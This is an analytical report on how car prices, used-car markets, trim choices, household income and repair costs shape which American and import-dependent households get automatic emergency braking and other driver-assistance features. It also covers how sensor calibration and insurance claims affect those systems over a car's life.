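The comparison is harder for a household with little savings. Repairs on the old sedan average only about $210 a month, but $5,000 may come due in a single week. A dealer will readily arrange a loan for another car, but credit for a repair is harder to get and often more expensive. Some households therefore replace a car that would have been cheaper to fix. Poor credit, however, is a reason to keep the old car, because it makes the car loan more expensive. At 14% interest instead of 7%, the new compact would cost another $3,800 over the three years.

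### What households actually do

The best evidence on these decisions comes from *What Makes You Hold on to That Old Car?* (Jin, Lazar and colleagues, 2022). It uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed the same American families since 1968, now every two years. Cars in the survey have no identification numbers, so the researchers matched them between interviews by household head, model year, make and body type. They obtained nearly 70,000 observations between 2003 and 2019. Over two years, households kept 59% of their cars, replaced 31% and got rid of 10% without replacing them.

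As expected, households were more likely to replace older cars. Among households with one car, the odds of replacing it rather than keeping it were about four times as high for a car at least 11 years old as for one under two. Among households with several cars, the odds of replacing a car between two and four years old were about six times as high if it was leased. A lease ends on a fixed date whether or not the car needs repairs, so leasing steadily supplies young, well-equipped used cars.

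One-car households earning under $25,000 had 24% lower odds of replacing their car than those earning $50,000 to $75,000, and 75% higher odds of giving it up without a replacement. Poorer households were also more sensitive to changes in income. In the lowest income group, a $10,000 raise was associated with about 11% lower odds of giving up the household's only car, but it made no measurable difference in the highest income group.

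Jin and colleagues also found that, among families with cars of the same age, those who had owned their car longer were less likely to part with it. Among one-car households, each extra year of ownership was associated with about 6% lower odds of replacement. They describe this as a feedback loop that lengthens the time between replacements, and suggest that payments for retiring old cars could break it. But families who dislike changing cars, or whose cars happen to be reliable, will also have owned theirs longer. Either would produce the same pattern even if length of ownership had no effect, in which case the payments could not work in the way they suggest.

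Their models predict individual decisions poorly. On households left out of the fitting, the best models were right 62% of the time, hardly better than the roughly 59% from guessing that every household keeps every car. This is unsurprising because the survey data don't include the car's condition, the repair bill or the price of a replacement, which are the main things an owner weighs. The data also cover only the years before the pandemic, when new cars were much cheaper. They show when a car leaves a household, but that usually means it was sold to another household rather than scrapped.

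### How expensive new cars keep old ones on the road

A car usually leaves the fleet when it needs a repair that costs more than the repair would add to its value. Suppose the transmission fails in the $6,400 sedan, and a scrapyard will pay $1,000 for the car as it stands. A similar car in working order costs $6,400, so the repair makes sense only if it costs less than $5,400. New-car prices affect this decision indirectly, by influencing the price of the working used car.

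When new cars become more expensive, some people who would have bought one buy a nearly new car instead. That raises the price of nearly new cars, so some of their usual buyers choose older ones, and so on down to the oldest cars. Some owners also put off replacing the car they have, which reduces the supply of used cars. If the working sedan becomes worth $7,300 as a result, it makes sense for the owner to pay for any repair up to $6,300, so a car that needs $6,000 of work now gets repaired instead of scrapped.

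Regulations that make new cars more expensive can lead people to keep their older cars longer. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht's *Differentiated Regulation* (1982), which examined emissions limits that applied only to new cars. Gruenspecht argued that stricter limits could increase total pollution for some years, because people would keep older, dirtier cars longer. A safety rule that raises new-car prices can similarly delay the scrapping of cars without the safety equipment.

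The size of the effect depends on the scrappage elasticity, the percentage change in the scrappage rate when used cars become 1% more valuable. This is hard to measure because scrapping also affects prices. When owners scrap many cars of one kind, the remaining ones become more valuable. Jacobsen and van Benthem, in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), got around this by using changes in gasoline prices. Expensive gasoline makes efficient used cars more valuable relative to inefficient ones, and scrapping does not cause that change. They combined American registrations with used-car prices and compared how scrappage changed for the two kinds of car. They estimated an elasticity of about −0.7, so a 10% rise in used-car values would lower scrappage by about 7%. In their simulations, people kept older cars longer under stricter fuel-economy standards, which eliminated 13 to 16% of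 the expected fuel savings. Bento, Roth and Zuo, in *Vehicle Lifetime Trends and Scrappage Behavior in the U.S. Used Car Market* (2018), estimated a weaker response of about −0.4.

By these estimates, if the 13.9% rise in asking prices for the oldest cars reflects their real value and lasts, it would lower their scrappage rate by roughly 6 to 10%. In the earlier turnover example, where owners scrap a tenth of old cars each year, a 10% drop would reduce that share to 9%, and the average old car would last about 11 more years instead of 10. The main effect would be that AEB reaches 95% of the fleet later.

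The Gruenspecht effect probably explains only part of the drop of about a fifth in scrappage over the past decade. With an elasticity of −0.7, used-car prices would have had to rise by roughly a third to cause a drop of that size, and with −0.4, by at least half. Prices jumped during the pandemic shortage, but they are unlikely to have averaged that high over the decade. Better durability must account for much of the change.

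Higher new-car prices do not always carry over to used cars, either. The three-year-old cars that Edmunds tracked in 2026 had cost 19% more when new than those it tracked in 2022, but they sold for only 2.5% more. The rise in used prices would look larger measured from a normal year, because the comparison starts at the peak of the shortage. The market for older cars looks more like what Gruenspecht predicted. Cox Automotive (2026) reports that auction prices were well above the previous year's, particularly for older and more affordable vehicles. But Cox's figures do not separate the effect of expensive new cars from that of the pandemic production cuts.

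### Options and the first buyer's choice

A household that does replace its car with a used one still gets only the equipment the first buyer chose. Carmakers sell most models in several versions, called trims, and the more expensive trims have more equipment. They have usually introduced driver assistance on the upper trims or in optional packages.

In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems in Top-Selling Vehicles in the United States*, Goddard, McDonald and colleagues (2022) listed the trims of the best-selling model year 2021 vehicles from ten large carmakers, for a total of 290 combinations of model and trim. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) was available on 70% of them, forward collision warning on 77% and blind spot monitoring on 78%. All three were more common on higher trims, and the link with trim level was much stronger for blind spot monitoring than for AEB.

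Trim packages that included at least one driver-assistance feature cost between $750 and $2,295, which adds $13 to $40 a month at average 2026 loan terms. A buyer who wanted only blind spot monitoring might also have had to pay for other items in the package, such as larger wheels or better seats. Versions with driver-assistance features had higher sticker prices for every body type, but they also had more equipment of other kinds, so the price difference is a poor measure of what the sensors cost.

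The carmaker's policy mattered as well as the price. All 20 pickup versions from foreign brands had AEB, compared with 58% of those from American brands. Among SUVs, 80% of foreign brands' versions had forward collision warning, compared with 65% of American brands' versions, even though the American brands' vehicles were more expensive on average. Goddard and colleagues did not weight versions by sales, so one that few people bought counts as much as a best seller. Their percentages therefore describe the versions on offer, and the share of 2021 cars built with AEB could be higher or lower.

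AEB is now standard on nearly all new cars, so used-car buyers will rarely need to check for it on models from 2023 or later. For cars from about 2015 to 2022, whether a car has AEB can depend as much on its trim as on its year. HLDI estimates that first buyers declined AEB on about 56% of the cars that offered it as an option. Those cars will probably never have it, because factory AEB needs sensors, wiring and brake software designed for the particular model, and a later owner cannot simply order it from the dealer.

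Resale value gives a car's first buyer only a limited reason to consider later owners. If a car lasts 20 years and the first owner sells it after six, later owners drive it for 70% of its life. If a $2,000 driver-assistance package held its value as well as the car did, a buyer who sold after three years would get back about $1,300, for a net cost of $700. But advertisements for used cars often omit driver assistance or describe it wrongly, and shoppers will not pay extra for equipment they don't know is there. First buyers who expect to get less back have less reason to choose the package.

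Basic trims are usually also the cheapest to buy used. A 2019 sedan without automatic emergency braking will tend to cost less than one of the same model and mileage that has it, and a household with a tight budget is more likely to buy the cheaper car. Poorer buyers can therefore end up with less equipment than richer ones even when their cars are the same age.

The same is now happening with adaptive cruise control combined with lane centering, which was optional or unavailable on most 2023 models. The number of 12-year-old cars that have it in 2035 will depend on what the original buyers of those models chose.

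## Which households have the equipment

Lower-income households drive older cars and often cheaper trims, so they probably have less driver assistance than richer ones. Few researchers have measured how much less. The most direct American studies concern older safety features, mainly electronic stability control and side airbags. They compare neighborhoods because vehicle registrations and crash reports don't include the owner's or driver's income.

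### Rich and poor neighborhoods

Researchers in Maryland picked 150 of the state's 483 ZIP codes at random and obtained a sample of the vehicles registered there in 2007. They used software from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to look up the standard equipment on 7,451 of them. Vehicles in the richest fifth of ZIP codes were about twice as likely as those in the poorest fifth to have stability control and side airbags as standard. The correlation between a ZIP code's median income and its share of vehicles with standard stability control was 0.50, so income accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that share.

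Stability control was still largely a luxury feature at the time. In 2006, only Audi, BMW, Infiniti, Mercedes and Porsche made it standard on every model, while Chevrolet, Ford and Mazda did not offer it on most of theirs. The twofold difference therefore dates from early in the feature's spread. It could hardly be that large today, since stability control was available on 80% of registered vehicles by 2023.

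The Maryland data also had gaps. The researchers knew the stability control status of only 72% of the vehicles and the side airbag status of 55%. If a model offered the equipment as an option, they could not tell whether a particular car had it. The income figures were from 1999, eight years before the registrations.

A larger problem is that ZIP-code averages do not show what individual households own. Suppose 24% of cars in a rich ZIP code have a feature, compared with 12% in a poor one. Suppose also that better-off households own three-quarters of the cars in the rich ZIP code and one-quarter in the poor one. Those averages could arise if, in both places, 30% of better-off households' cars had the feature and only 6% of lower-income households' cars did. The twofold difference between ZIP codes would then understate a fivefold difference between households.

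But the same averages could arise if income made no difference within either ZIP code. People in the poor one might mostly drive pickups, for example, which got the feature late. Inferring individual differences from group averages is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Here, the averages could either overstate or understate the difference income makes.

Kristi Metzger and her colleagues at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2020) used census tracts, which are usually smaller than ZIP codes, and a much larger sample. They started with New Jersey's crash records from 2010 to 2017. Drivers who crash are not typical of all drivers, so the researchers kept only those whose crash was caused by one other driver. Almost anyone can be hit by someone else, so these 983,372 drivers should roughly represent the people on the road. They then used each car's identification number to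 find its model year and safety equipment.

In every age group, drivers from richer neighborhoods had newer and safer cars. Among young drivers, the median car was 11 years old in the lowest-income tracts and 6 in the highest-income ones. Young drivers from high-income neighborhoods were 53% more likely to have side airbags than those from low-income neighborhoods. Among drivers aged 65 and over, the difference was 35%.

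The ages of the two groups of young drivers' cars overlapped a good deal. A quarter of drivers in the poorest tracts had a car no more than 6 years old, the median age in the richest tracts. A quarter of those in the richest tracts had a car at least 11 years old, the median age in the poorest. Neighborhood income therefore predicts the average age of cars fairly well, but not the age of a particular driver's car.

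The New Jersey method records the car a person was driving, even if someone else owned it. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that nearly two in five drivers in fatal crashes are in a vehicle registered to someone else. The method also gives more weight to people who drive a lot, since they have more chances to be hit. It is therefore better suited to measuring which cars are on the road than which cars households own.

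Using crashes in which the driver was not at fault to estimate which households have automatic emergency braking (AEB) would need some care. A car that brakes hard by itself might be hit from behind more often, so cars with AEB could be overrepresented in these crashes. Side airbags don't raise this problem because they don't affect whether another driver hits the car.

Rear cameras are the first driver-assistance feature studied in this way by both race and income. In *Understanding Motor Vehicle Crash Disparities Across Driver Demographics* (2025), a Virginia Tech dissertation, Noyola used public vehicle information to identify which cars in New Jersey crash reports had a camera. She compared drivers by race and by the income of their ZIP code, looking at who had a camera and at the odds of a crash while reversing. Earlier work on such features relied on data from manufacturers or insurers,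 which outsiders usually cannot get. Her income measure has the same weakness as the Maryland one, but other researchers could use her method to study AEB.

### New-car and used-car buyers

Mason and colleagues surveyed 2,267 car buyers about their incomes and cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. The respondents had all bought a car in the previous five years, from model year 2014 or later, with at least one driver-assistance feature.

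| | Bought new | Bought used |
|---|---|---|
| Median model year | 2023 | 2020 |
| Income under $50,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Income over $100,000 | 42% | 29% |
| Reported adaptive cruise control | 83% | 76% |
| Reported lane centering | 66% | 49% |

The equipment figures are much too high to describe the fleet, because the researchers looked online for people who had recently driven a car with adaptive cruise control, lane centering or lane keeping. Many respondents probably also confused lane centering with lane keeping. Nearly half of the used-car buyers reported lane centering on cars with a median model year of 2020. But even in 2023, only 54% of models offered it together with adaptive cruise control, mostly as an option. Another 18% of used-car buyers and 15% of new-car buyers were not sure whether they had it.

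The odds of having bought a car new rather than used were about 2.3 times as high for buyers earning over $125,000 as for those earning under $50,000. But if income affected equipment only through that choice, the richer group would have reported lane centering just 3 or 4 percentage points more often. Most of the difference in equipment between rich and poor households must therefore lie elsewhere, most likely among people whose cars have no driver assistance, whom the survey excluded.

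Used-car buyers who had the equipment used it about as often as new-car buyers did. About 17% of each group turned on adaptive cruise control almost every time they drove. There is also little sign that used-car buyers care less about safety equipment. In an earlier survey by Reagan and colleagues (2023), which Mason and colleagues summarize, 37% of used-car buyers had considered only vehicles with crash avoidance features, compared with 31% of new-car buyers. That survey also covered only people whose cars had such equipment, so it doesn't show what other used-car buyers wanted. Still, price and supply seem to explain the gap better than lack of interest does.

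### How much older poorer households' cars are

The National Household Travel Survey, which the federal government runs every few years, asks about income and vehicles. *Applying a Health Equity Lens to Work-Related Motor Vehicle Safety* (Pratt and Hagan-Haynes, 2023) reports that in 2017, the average vehicle was 12.48 years old in households earning $15,000 to $24,999 and 8.84 years old in those earning $100,000 to $124,999.

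The gap in vehicle age is slightly larger between broader income groups. Vehicles averaged 13 years old in all households earning under $25,000 and 8.9 years old in those earning over $100,000, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2018). These figures are the ages of the vehicles, although the site describes them as how long households keep their vehicles.

The gap in vehicle age between low- and high-income households dates back to at least 2001. In that year's survey, the average model year was 1991.3 in households earning under $25,000 and 1995.7 in those earning $100,000 or more, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Mean Personal Vehicle Model Year by Household Income*. The difference was 4.4 years, compared with 4.6 in 2009 and 4.1 in 2017.

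According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. households are holding on to their vehicles longer* (2018), the gap in vehicle age between richer and poorer households narrowed slightly after 2009 because richer households' vehicles aged faster. Poorer households' vehicles also aged, by about a year.

These comparisons use the same dollar limits in every year, although $25,000 bought much less in 2017 than in 2001. The bottom group therefore became a poorer part of the population, while the top group took in more moderately well-off households. The first change would widen the gap in vehicle age and the second would narrow it, so a half-year change in the gap means little.

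*Summary of Travel Trends* (Bricka, Reuscher and colleagues, 2024) puts the average age of household vehicles at 10.3 years in the 2022 survey, the same as in 2017, but it has no breakdown by income to show whether the gap has changed. The average age of passenger cars rose from 10.1 to 10.7 years, while that of SUVs fell to 7.8. Households that buy inexpensive used sedans may therefore have fallen further behind.

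The sample was only 7,500 households, and the overall average has a margin of error of 0.23 years. For an income group with a tenth of the vehicles, the margin would be about three times as large, or 0.7 years. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 3.6 years but not a change of a few months.

### From an age gap to an equipment gap

No one has measured the adoption delay for AEB directly, but the age gap allows a rough estimate. If lower-income households' cars differed from those of higher-income households only in being 3.6 years older, the share equipped with AEB would trail by 3.6 years. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) expects that share to grow by 4.6 percentage points a year between 2023 and 2028, so the gap would be about 17 percentage points.

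The next table extends this illustration over time, putting the higher-income group 1.8 years ahead of the whole fleet and the lower-income group 1.8 years behind. Each group's share comes from a smooth curve through HLDI's figures for the fleet, which are 5% in 2018, 28% in 2023, 51% in 2028 and 95% in 2045.

| Year | AEB in higher-income group | AEB in lower-income group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
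| 2018 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 2023 | 36% | 17% | 19 points |
| 2026 | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 2030 | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| 2035 | 81% | 70% | 11 points |
| 2045 | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

The delay is 3.6 years in every row, but the gap widens and then closes. It is widest when the feature is spreading fastest, because each year of delay then adds the most percentage points to the gap. Two surveys taken ten years apart could therefore show very different gaps even if lower-income households waited just as long both times.

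In 2018, the higher-income group is about five times as likely as the lower-income group to have AEB. In 2023 it is about twice as likely, similar to the difference that the Maryland researchers found for stability control. By 2045 the two groups are nearly equally likely to have AEB, but the lower-income group is about twice as likely to be without it.

By then, newer equipment will have reopened the gap. The same 3.6-year delay implies a gap of about 5 points for stability control today, since HLDI expects its availability to rise by only 1.4 points a year until 2034. For adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which HLDI expects to spread by just over 3 points a year until 2029, the implied gap is already about 11 points. Lower-income households are therefore close to catching up on stability control, which dates from the 1990s, while their gap on AEB is near its widest and they are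 starting to fall behind on lane centering.

The weakest assumption is that the whole range of ages shifts by 3.6 years. Lower-income households could instead have a fair number of newish cars and a long tail of very old ones, which would produce the same average. In an extreme case, each group would lose cars at a constant rate regardless of the cars' age, and carmakers would put a feature on all new cars at once. Lower-income households would then reach 50% only about two and a half years after higher-income ones, but they would reach 95% about 11 years later. The gap would peak at about 13 percentage points, compared with 20 if the delay were always 3.6 years. Scaling the AEB estimate down in the same proportion reduces it from 17 points to about 11.

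But cheaper trims widen the gap between income groups, probably by only a little. AEB was optional on 15.7% of the fleet in 2023. If 54% of those cars in the higher-income group had it and 34% in the lower-income group did, the gap would widen by about 3 percentage points. The effect should be larger for lane centering, which has remained optional on many more new cars.

Both groups in this illustration are also broad averages. An income of $100,000 to $125,000 was comfortable but not exceptional in 2017, so the gap between the poorest and richest households is probably larger. A household average can also hide differences between its cars, for example if the parents drive a new SUV and a teenager drives an old sedan.

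### Households without a car

Many of the poorest households have no car to equip with driver-assistance technology. The Federal Highway Administration's *Vehicles and Travel Demand* (2025) reports that nearly 30% of households with incomes under $25,000 had no vehicle, compared with under 4% of those with incomes above $100,000. The agency dates these shares to 2022 but cites census data from 2019. Pratt and Hagan-Haynes give a similar figure of 24.3% for lower-income households in 2017. They also report that 19.8% of households with a Black householder had no access to a vehicle in 2010, compared with 8.6% of all households.

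Nationwide, 10.7 million households, or 8.4%, had no vehicle in 2022, according to Bricka and colleagues. The share was 11.9% in metropolitan areas of at least 3 million people, where buses and trains make it easier to live without a car. It was still 7.2% in rural counties, where a household without a car often depends on someone else's.

Statistics about cars leave out households without one, so they understate the difference in access. In the illustration for 2026, 33% of lower-income households' cars and 50% of higher-income households' cars have AEB. If 30% of lower-income households and 4% of higher-income households had no car, and the rest had exactly one each, then 23% of lower-income households would own a car with AEB, compared with 48% of higher-income households. That is a gap of 25 points instead of 17.

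People without a car still benefit from equipment in other people's cars. They ride with relatives and in taxis, and when they walk, AEB that detects pedestrians can protect them if the approaching car has it. That protection depends on how common the system is among cars in their neighborhood. If those cars are old, people without a car get the benefit later, as do their neighbors who own one.

### Countries supplied by used imports

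The wait is even longer in countries that import many of their cars secondhand from richer ones. The European Union, Japan, the United States and South Korea exported about 23 million used light vehicles between 2015 and 2020, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Used Vehicles and the Environment* (2021). Around 66% went to developing and transitional countries. Africa received 24% of the total, and Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia together received 14%.

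The EU supplied 49% of these vehicles, Japan 26%, the United States 18% and South Korea 8%, according to *Updates & Progress* (2022), a summary by the FIA, the international motoring federation. The EU's share includes sales between member countries, so some of these vehicles go to the older fleets within Europe.

The American share is about 4.1 million vehicles in six years, or nearly 700,000 a year. That is about 5% of the roughly 13 million that now leave the American fleet each year. Exports therefore take few cars from lower-income American buyers, although they can make up much of the supply in a small importing country.

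Figures for Africa's share vary widely. When UNEP (2020) announced its first report on the subject, which covered 14 million vehicles exported from 2015 to 2018, it said 80% went to low- and middle-income countries, "with more than half going to Africa". But the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New UNEP report highlights importance of used vehicle flows* gives 70% for developing countries from the same report. *Africa's reliance on used cars fuelling pollution*, an article on the science news site SciDev.Net, reports that Africa took 40% of the vehicles that went to low- and middle-income countries. Forty percent of 70% is 28% of all exports, which is close to the later figure of 24%, so the announcement probably overstated Africa's share.

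Brookings' *Figure of the week* reports that used vehicles imported into Africa tend to be very old and below Western roadworthiness standards, and attributes this to weak import rules and strong demand for inexpensive cars. A 15-year-old car imported this year was built in 2011, when automatic emergency braking was rare even on new models.

Carmakers have put automatic emergency braking (AEB) on nearly all new American cars since about model year 2023. A country that imported only 15-year-old American cars would therefore get AEB on nearly all of its imports from around 2038. If each car lasted another ten years after import, AEB would reach half of that country's fleet around 2043 and nearly all of it by 2048, provided the systems still worked. Each year taken off the age of the imports would bring these dates forward by a year, but younger cars cost more.

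### What nobody has measured

No recent national data link AEB or lane centering to household income. HLDI's estimates cover the whole fleet and are not broken down by owner.

The federal records of fatal crashes that Goodall used cover the whole country, but an analysis by income that used them as a substitute would miss most of the cars that lower-income households drive. In *Vehicle Age and Driver Assistance Technologies in Fatal Crashes*, which compares teenage and middle-aged drivers, every vehicle whose driver-assistance status was on record was five years old or newer. The researchers also counted adaptive cruise control as present only if it was standard, so they counted cars that had it as an option as not having it.

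Researchers could improve the estimate with existing data. The travel survey gives each household's income and the ages of its vehicles, and HLDI estimates how many cars of each model year have AEB. Combining the two would replace the assumed 3.6-year shift with the actual spread of vehicle ages in each income group. Repeating the New Jersey study with recent crashes would be a useful check, because it would use each car's make and model as well as its age. Neither method would show whether lower-income households more often own the versions without optional equipment. For that, researchers would need manufacturers' build records for individual cars, matched to their current owners' incomes.

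## Repairs, sensor calibration and insurance

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) protects a car's third owner only if the camera and radar still work and point in the right direction. A stone, a parking-lot bump or a minor crash can damage or misalign them. On an old car, fixing them can cost a large part of the car's value.

### Replacing a windshield

Suppose a stone cracks the windshield in front of the camera when the compact SUV from 2026 is ten years old and belongs to its third owner. The shop plugs a scan tool into the car's diagnostic port to read any stored fault codes, then orders new glass. To suit the camera, the glass must be free of distortion and have the camera bracket in exactly the right place. Ford approves only its own glass, and Toyota warns that the black border on other companies' glass may block the camera's view.

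The technician moves the camera to the new windshield and calibrates it, which means re-aiming it so that the software measures position and distance correctly. For a static calibration, the technician parks the car on a level floor and sets up printed targets at measured distances. The software compares where the targets appear in the image with where they should be, and stores the correction. For a dynamic calibration, the technician drives the car under set conditions, typically at a steady speed on a road with clear lane markings, while the software adjusts. Many cars need both. The technician then scans the car again to check that no fault codes remain.

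*Cost of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Repairs* (2023), by the motorists' federation AAA, priced this job for three 2023 models, the Ford F-150, Nissan Rogue and Toyota Camry. Insurance estimators in Michigan and Southern California prepared the bills, which averaged $1,440, including $360 for moving and calibrating the camera. Calibration may cost more now. A 2026 report by CCC Intelligent Solutions, a software company that serves car insurers, puts the average fee at about $486, according to The Executive Brief's *REPAIR Act targets automaker “gateways” that keep independents from fixing modern cars*.

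The $360 leaves out the extra cost of the glass. A simple windshield replacement can cost as little as $250, according to IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023), while cars with front crash prevention are much more likely to have glass claims of $1,000 or more. IIHS thinks calibration probably explains much of the difference. But AAA's average bill would still have been $1,080 without the camera work, so the glass may account for more of the difference than calibration does.

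Americans replace more than 14.5 million windshields a year, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New vehicle technologies result in costlier collisions, AAA finds* (2018). That is about one for every 20 vehicles, so a car that lasts 20 years will need one new windshield on average.

### Damage to bumpers and mirrors

AAA also priced three kinds of minor crash damage on the same models.

| Repair | Average bill | Part due to driver assistance |
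|---|---|---|
| Windshield | $1,440 | $360 |
| Side mirror with camera | $1,508 | $1,067 |
| Rear bumper with parking sensors | $1,698 | $685 |
| Front bumper and grille, with radar | $11,708 | $1,541 |

AAA's estimate that driver assistance accounts for 37.6% of repair costs is an average of the percentages for four types of repair, so a mirror repair counts as much as a front-end collision repair. Driver assistance accounts for 22% of the four repairs' combined cost. Neither figure describes a typical year's repairs, because AAA did not weight the repairs by how often they occur.

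The price of a replacement sensor can depend on where the car was assembled, which a used-car buyer is unlikely to check. A front radar for the Nissan Rogue cost $929 for cars assembled in the United States and $1,560 for those assembled in Japan. A wheel alignment can also lead to a calibration bill, because the camera's software uses the steering angle to calculate the car's direction.

AAA's earlier study, from 2018, found that driver assistance could add up to $3,000 to the cost of repairing minor damage. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them can't show whether repairs have become cheaper overall. AAA did find that calibration itself cost less in 2023, because it had become routine and shops were billing standard times for it.

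All of these bills are for nearly new cars. CCC's report estimates that repairs on vehicles up to six years old cost over 50% more than repairs on older ones. Older cars have fewer sensors, and shops can more often use secondhand parts on them. But insurers also write off old cars with expensive damage, so the average for completed repairs leaves those cars out and makes old cars look cheaper to fix than they are.

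### When the owner cannot pay

A household earning $40,000 a year before tax would need almost two weeks' income to pay AAA's average cost for a windshield replacement. A cheaper shop might replace the glass without calibrating the sensors, and the car would still drive normally.

If the camera or radar fails completely, the car usually shows a warning light and shuts down the features that depend on it. One camera often supports several features, so a single fault can disable AEB, lane keeping and automatic high beams. The owner can keep driving, as many people do with a check-engine light on. The car still counts toward the share of vehicles equipped with AEB, even though its AEB no longer works.

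A badly aimed sensor can be hard to notice. AAA says that it may trigger a warning or a fault code, which implies that some do not. A one-degree error shifts the sensor's aim by less than 2 feet at a distance of 100 feet, but by more than 5 feet at 300 feet, almost half the width of a highway lane. The software could then mistake a car in the next lane for one directly ahead, or miss a car that is ahead. Drivers who get false alarms or sudden braking may switch the system off, and IIHS warns that the trouble of repairs could also lead drivers to do so.

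These failures build up as cars get older. If one car in 20 gets a new windshield each year, 54% of 15-year-old cars will have had at least one replacement. If shops failed to calibrate the camera properly after one replacement in five, about 11% of 15-year-old cars would have a badly aimed camera. The one-in-five rate is an assumption, and the true rate is probably higher among owners who pay for repairs themselves.

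### Problems after repairs and with age

IIHS contacted more than 3,000 owners of cars with front crash prevention, blind spot monitoring or driver-assistance cameras. Most had never needed these features repaired. Among the nearly 500 who had, about half reported problems with the feature afterward. About two-thirds reported problems when the repair involved a new windshield and nearly three-quarters when it followed a crash, compared with fewer than half for other repairs. Some owners needed the same feature repaired more than once.

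About two-thirds of the repairs included calibration, and owners reported more problems after those repairs than after the rest. IIHS takes this as a sign that shops are struggling with calibration. Calibration may also be more common in harder repairs, since carmakers require it whenever a shop removes a sensor. The owners judged for themselves what counted as a problem, and nobody tested their cars. The survey therefore supports the claim that repairs cause problems better than it supports the claim that half of repaired systems fail to prevent crashes.

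For most of these owners, insurance or a warranty paid the whole repair bill, apart from any deductible. About 40% of the cars were from model year 2019 or later. Only a little over 5% of the owners said they would not buy another car with the feature. Owners who had to pay the full repair bill on a 12-year-old car might answer differently.

Sensors appear to last well if nothing hits them. IIHS reports that Honda and Subaru crash avoidance systems reduced insurance claims by about the same amount in cars more than five years old as in newer ones. Insurance records don't show whether a system is working, so the older group must have included some cars with faulty systems. If many had failed, the average reduction would have been smaller. But a car a little over five years old has often had only one or two owners, so this result doesn't establish how well the systems work in cars 12 or 15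 years old, the age at which lower-income households typically buy them.

### Total losses

Insurers generally declare a car a total loss when repairs would cost more than the car's value minus what a salvage yard would pay for it. Some states instead set the limit at a fixed percentage of the car's value. Sensors raise the repair cost, but they affect whether a car is declared a total loss only when the cost of the other repairs is already close to the limit.

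Suppose salvage yards pay 20% of a car's value, so insurers write off cars whose repairs would cost more than 80% of their value. AAA's front-end repair costs $11,708 with the sensors and would cost $10,167 without them. The added cost turns a repair into a total loss only for cars worth between about $12,700 and $14,600. Insurers would write off cheaper cars and repair more expensive ones with or without the sensors.

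Cheaper cars reach the total-loss limit with less damage. An insurer will repair a $7,000 car that needs $4,500 of bodywork, because the limit is $5,600. Adding $1,541 for the radar and other sensors brings the bill to $6,041 and makes the car a total loss. AAA considers a car likely to be a total loss anyway if the crash was severe enough to break the windshield camera.

Rebuilders buy some written-off cars at auction, repair them and sell them at a discount with a salvage title, which records the earlier total loss. These cars appeal to buyers with little money, who may have no way of knowing whether the rebuilder replaced and calibrated the sensors. AAA (2023) advises owners to ask for proof of proper calibration after any repair, but a later buyer will rarely see that proof.

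### Equipped cars last longer

More expensive repairs should shorten the lives of cars with driver-assistance technology, while avoided crashes should lengthen them. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) found in 2019 that Honda and Subaru vehicles with effective crash avoidance systems stayed in the fleet longer than those without. It had found the same in 2014 for cars with electronic stability control.

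Avoided crashes could produce this kind of difference even if each remaining crash became more likely to end in a total loss. In the earlier turnover example, 1.5% of cars leave the fleet each year up to age ten, so 86 of every 100 are left after ten years. If crashes cause all of these departures and driver assistance prevents 15% of them, 88 cars are left. If the sensors also make each remaining crash 5% more likely to end in a total loss, a little over 87 are left.

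The equipped cars may also have lasted longer for other reasons. Buyers who paid for crash avoidance when it was optional probably had more money to spend on maintenance. They also tended to buy higher trims, which are worth more at every age and therefore worth repairing for longer.

HLDI says longer-lasting cars could slow fleet turnover, but it left this out of its forecasts because small changes in attrition barely affect them. The example supports that choice, since a difference of one or two cars in 100 would barely change the national figures. If cars with AEB lasted longer, people who buy old cars would benefit slightly, because AEB would be more common among the cars left from a model year than it was when that model year was new.

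### Fewer claims, but larger ones

HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) has the most detailed recent figures on how driver assistance affects insurance costs. Mazda told HLDI which equipment each car had, and HLDI compared claims for cars with and without that equipment. The comparison covered more than 11 million insured vehicle years and adjusted for model, state, driver's age and other factors.

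The results differ between collision cover and property damage liability. Collision cover pays for damage to the policyholder's own car when the policyholder is at fault. Property damage liability pays for damage the policyholder does to other people's cars and property.

| Mazda equipment | Own-car claims | Own-car payouts | Claims for damage to others | Payouts for damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
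| AEB and collision warning (2015–18) | −3% | about 0 | −13% | −10% |
| Same, plus adaptive cruise control and lane keeping (2016–18) | −5% | −3% | −19% | −21% |
| Same, with pedestrian detection (from 2018) | −16% | −14%* | −30% | −33% |
| Same, plus driver attention alert and rear AEB (from 2021) | −17% | −11%* | −39% | −37% |

\* *Not statistically significant.*

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents many crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. The driver behind usually has to pay for the damage to the other car, so the reductions are larger for damage to others than for damage to the driver's own car. In cars with only AEB and collision warning, claims for damage to the driver's own car became 3% less frequent but about 4% larger on average, so insurers saved almost nothing on them.

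Expensive sensors are one likely reason the average claim rose. Another reason HLDI gives is that the systems prevent many minor crashes, so a larger share of the remaining ones are serious. For Mazdas with the 2015–18 systems, own-car claims in the most expensive tenth became more common. Those Mazdas are now reaching buyers of older used cars, and they offer much smaller savings than the newer ones.

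The real savings may be smaller than those in the table. HLDI also found 3 to 9% fewer claims for Mazdas with a head-up display, which projects the speed and other information onto the windshield. HLDI suggests that the display may help drivers keep their eyes on the road, but people who buy expensive trims may also be safer drivers. The same bias could affect the results for AEB.

### What reaches the premium

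The median own-car claim for these Mazdas rose from $1,767 in 2014 to $4,750 in 2024, an increase of 169%. The driver-assistance bundles raised the average claim by at most 7%, so most of the increase must come from causes other than the extra sensors, such as more expensive parts and labor.

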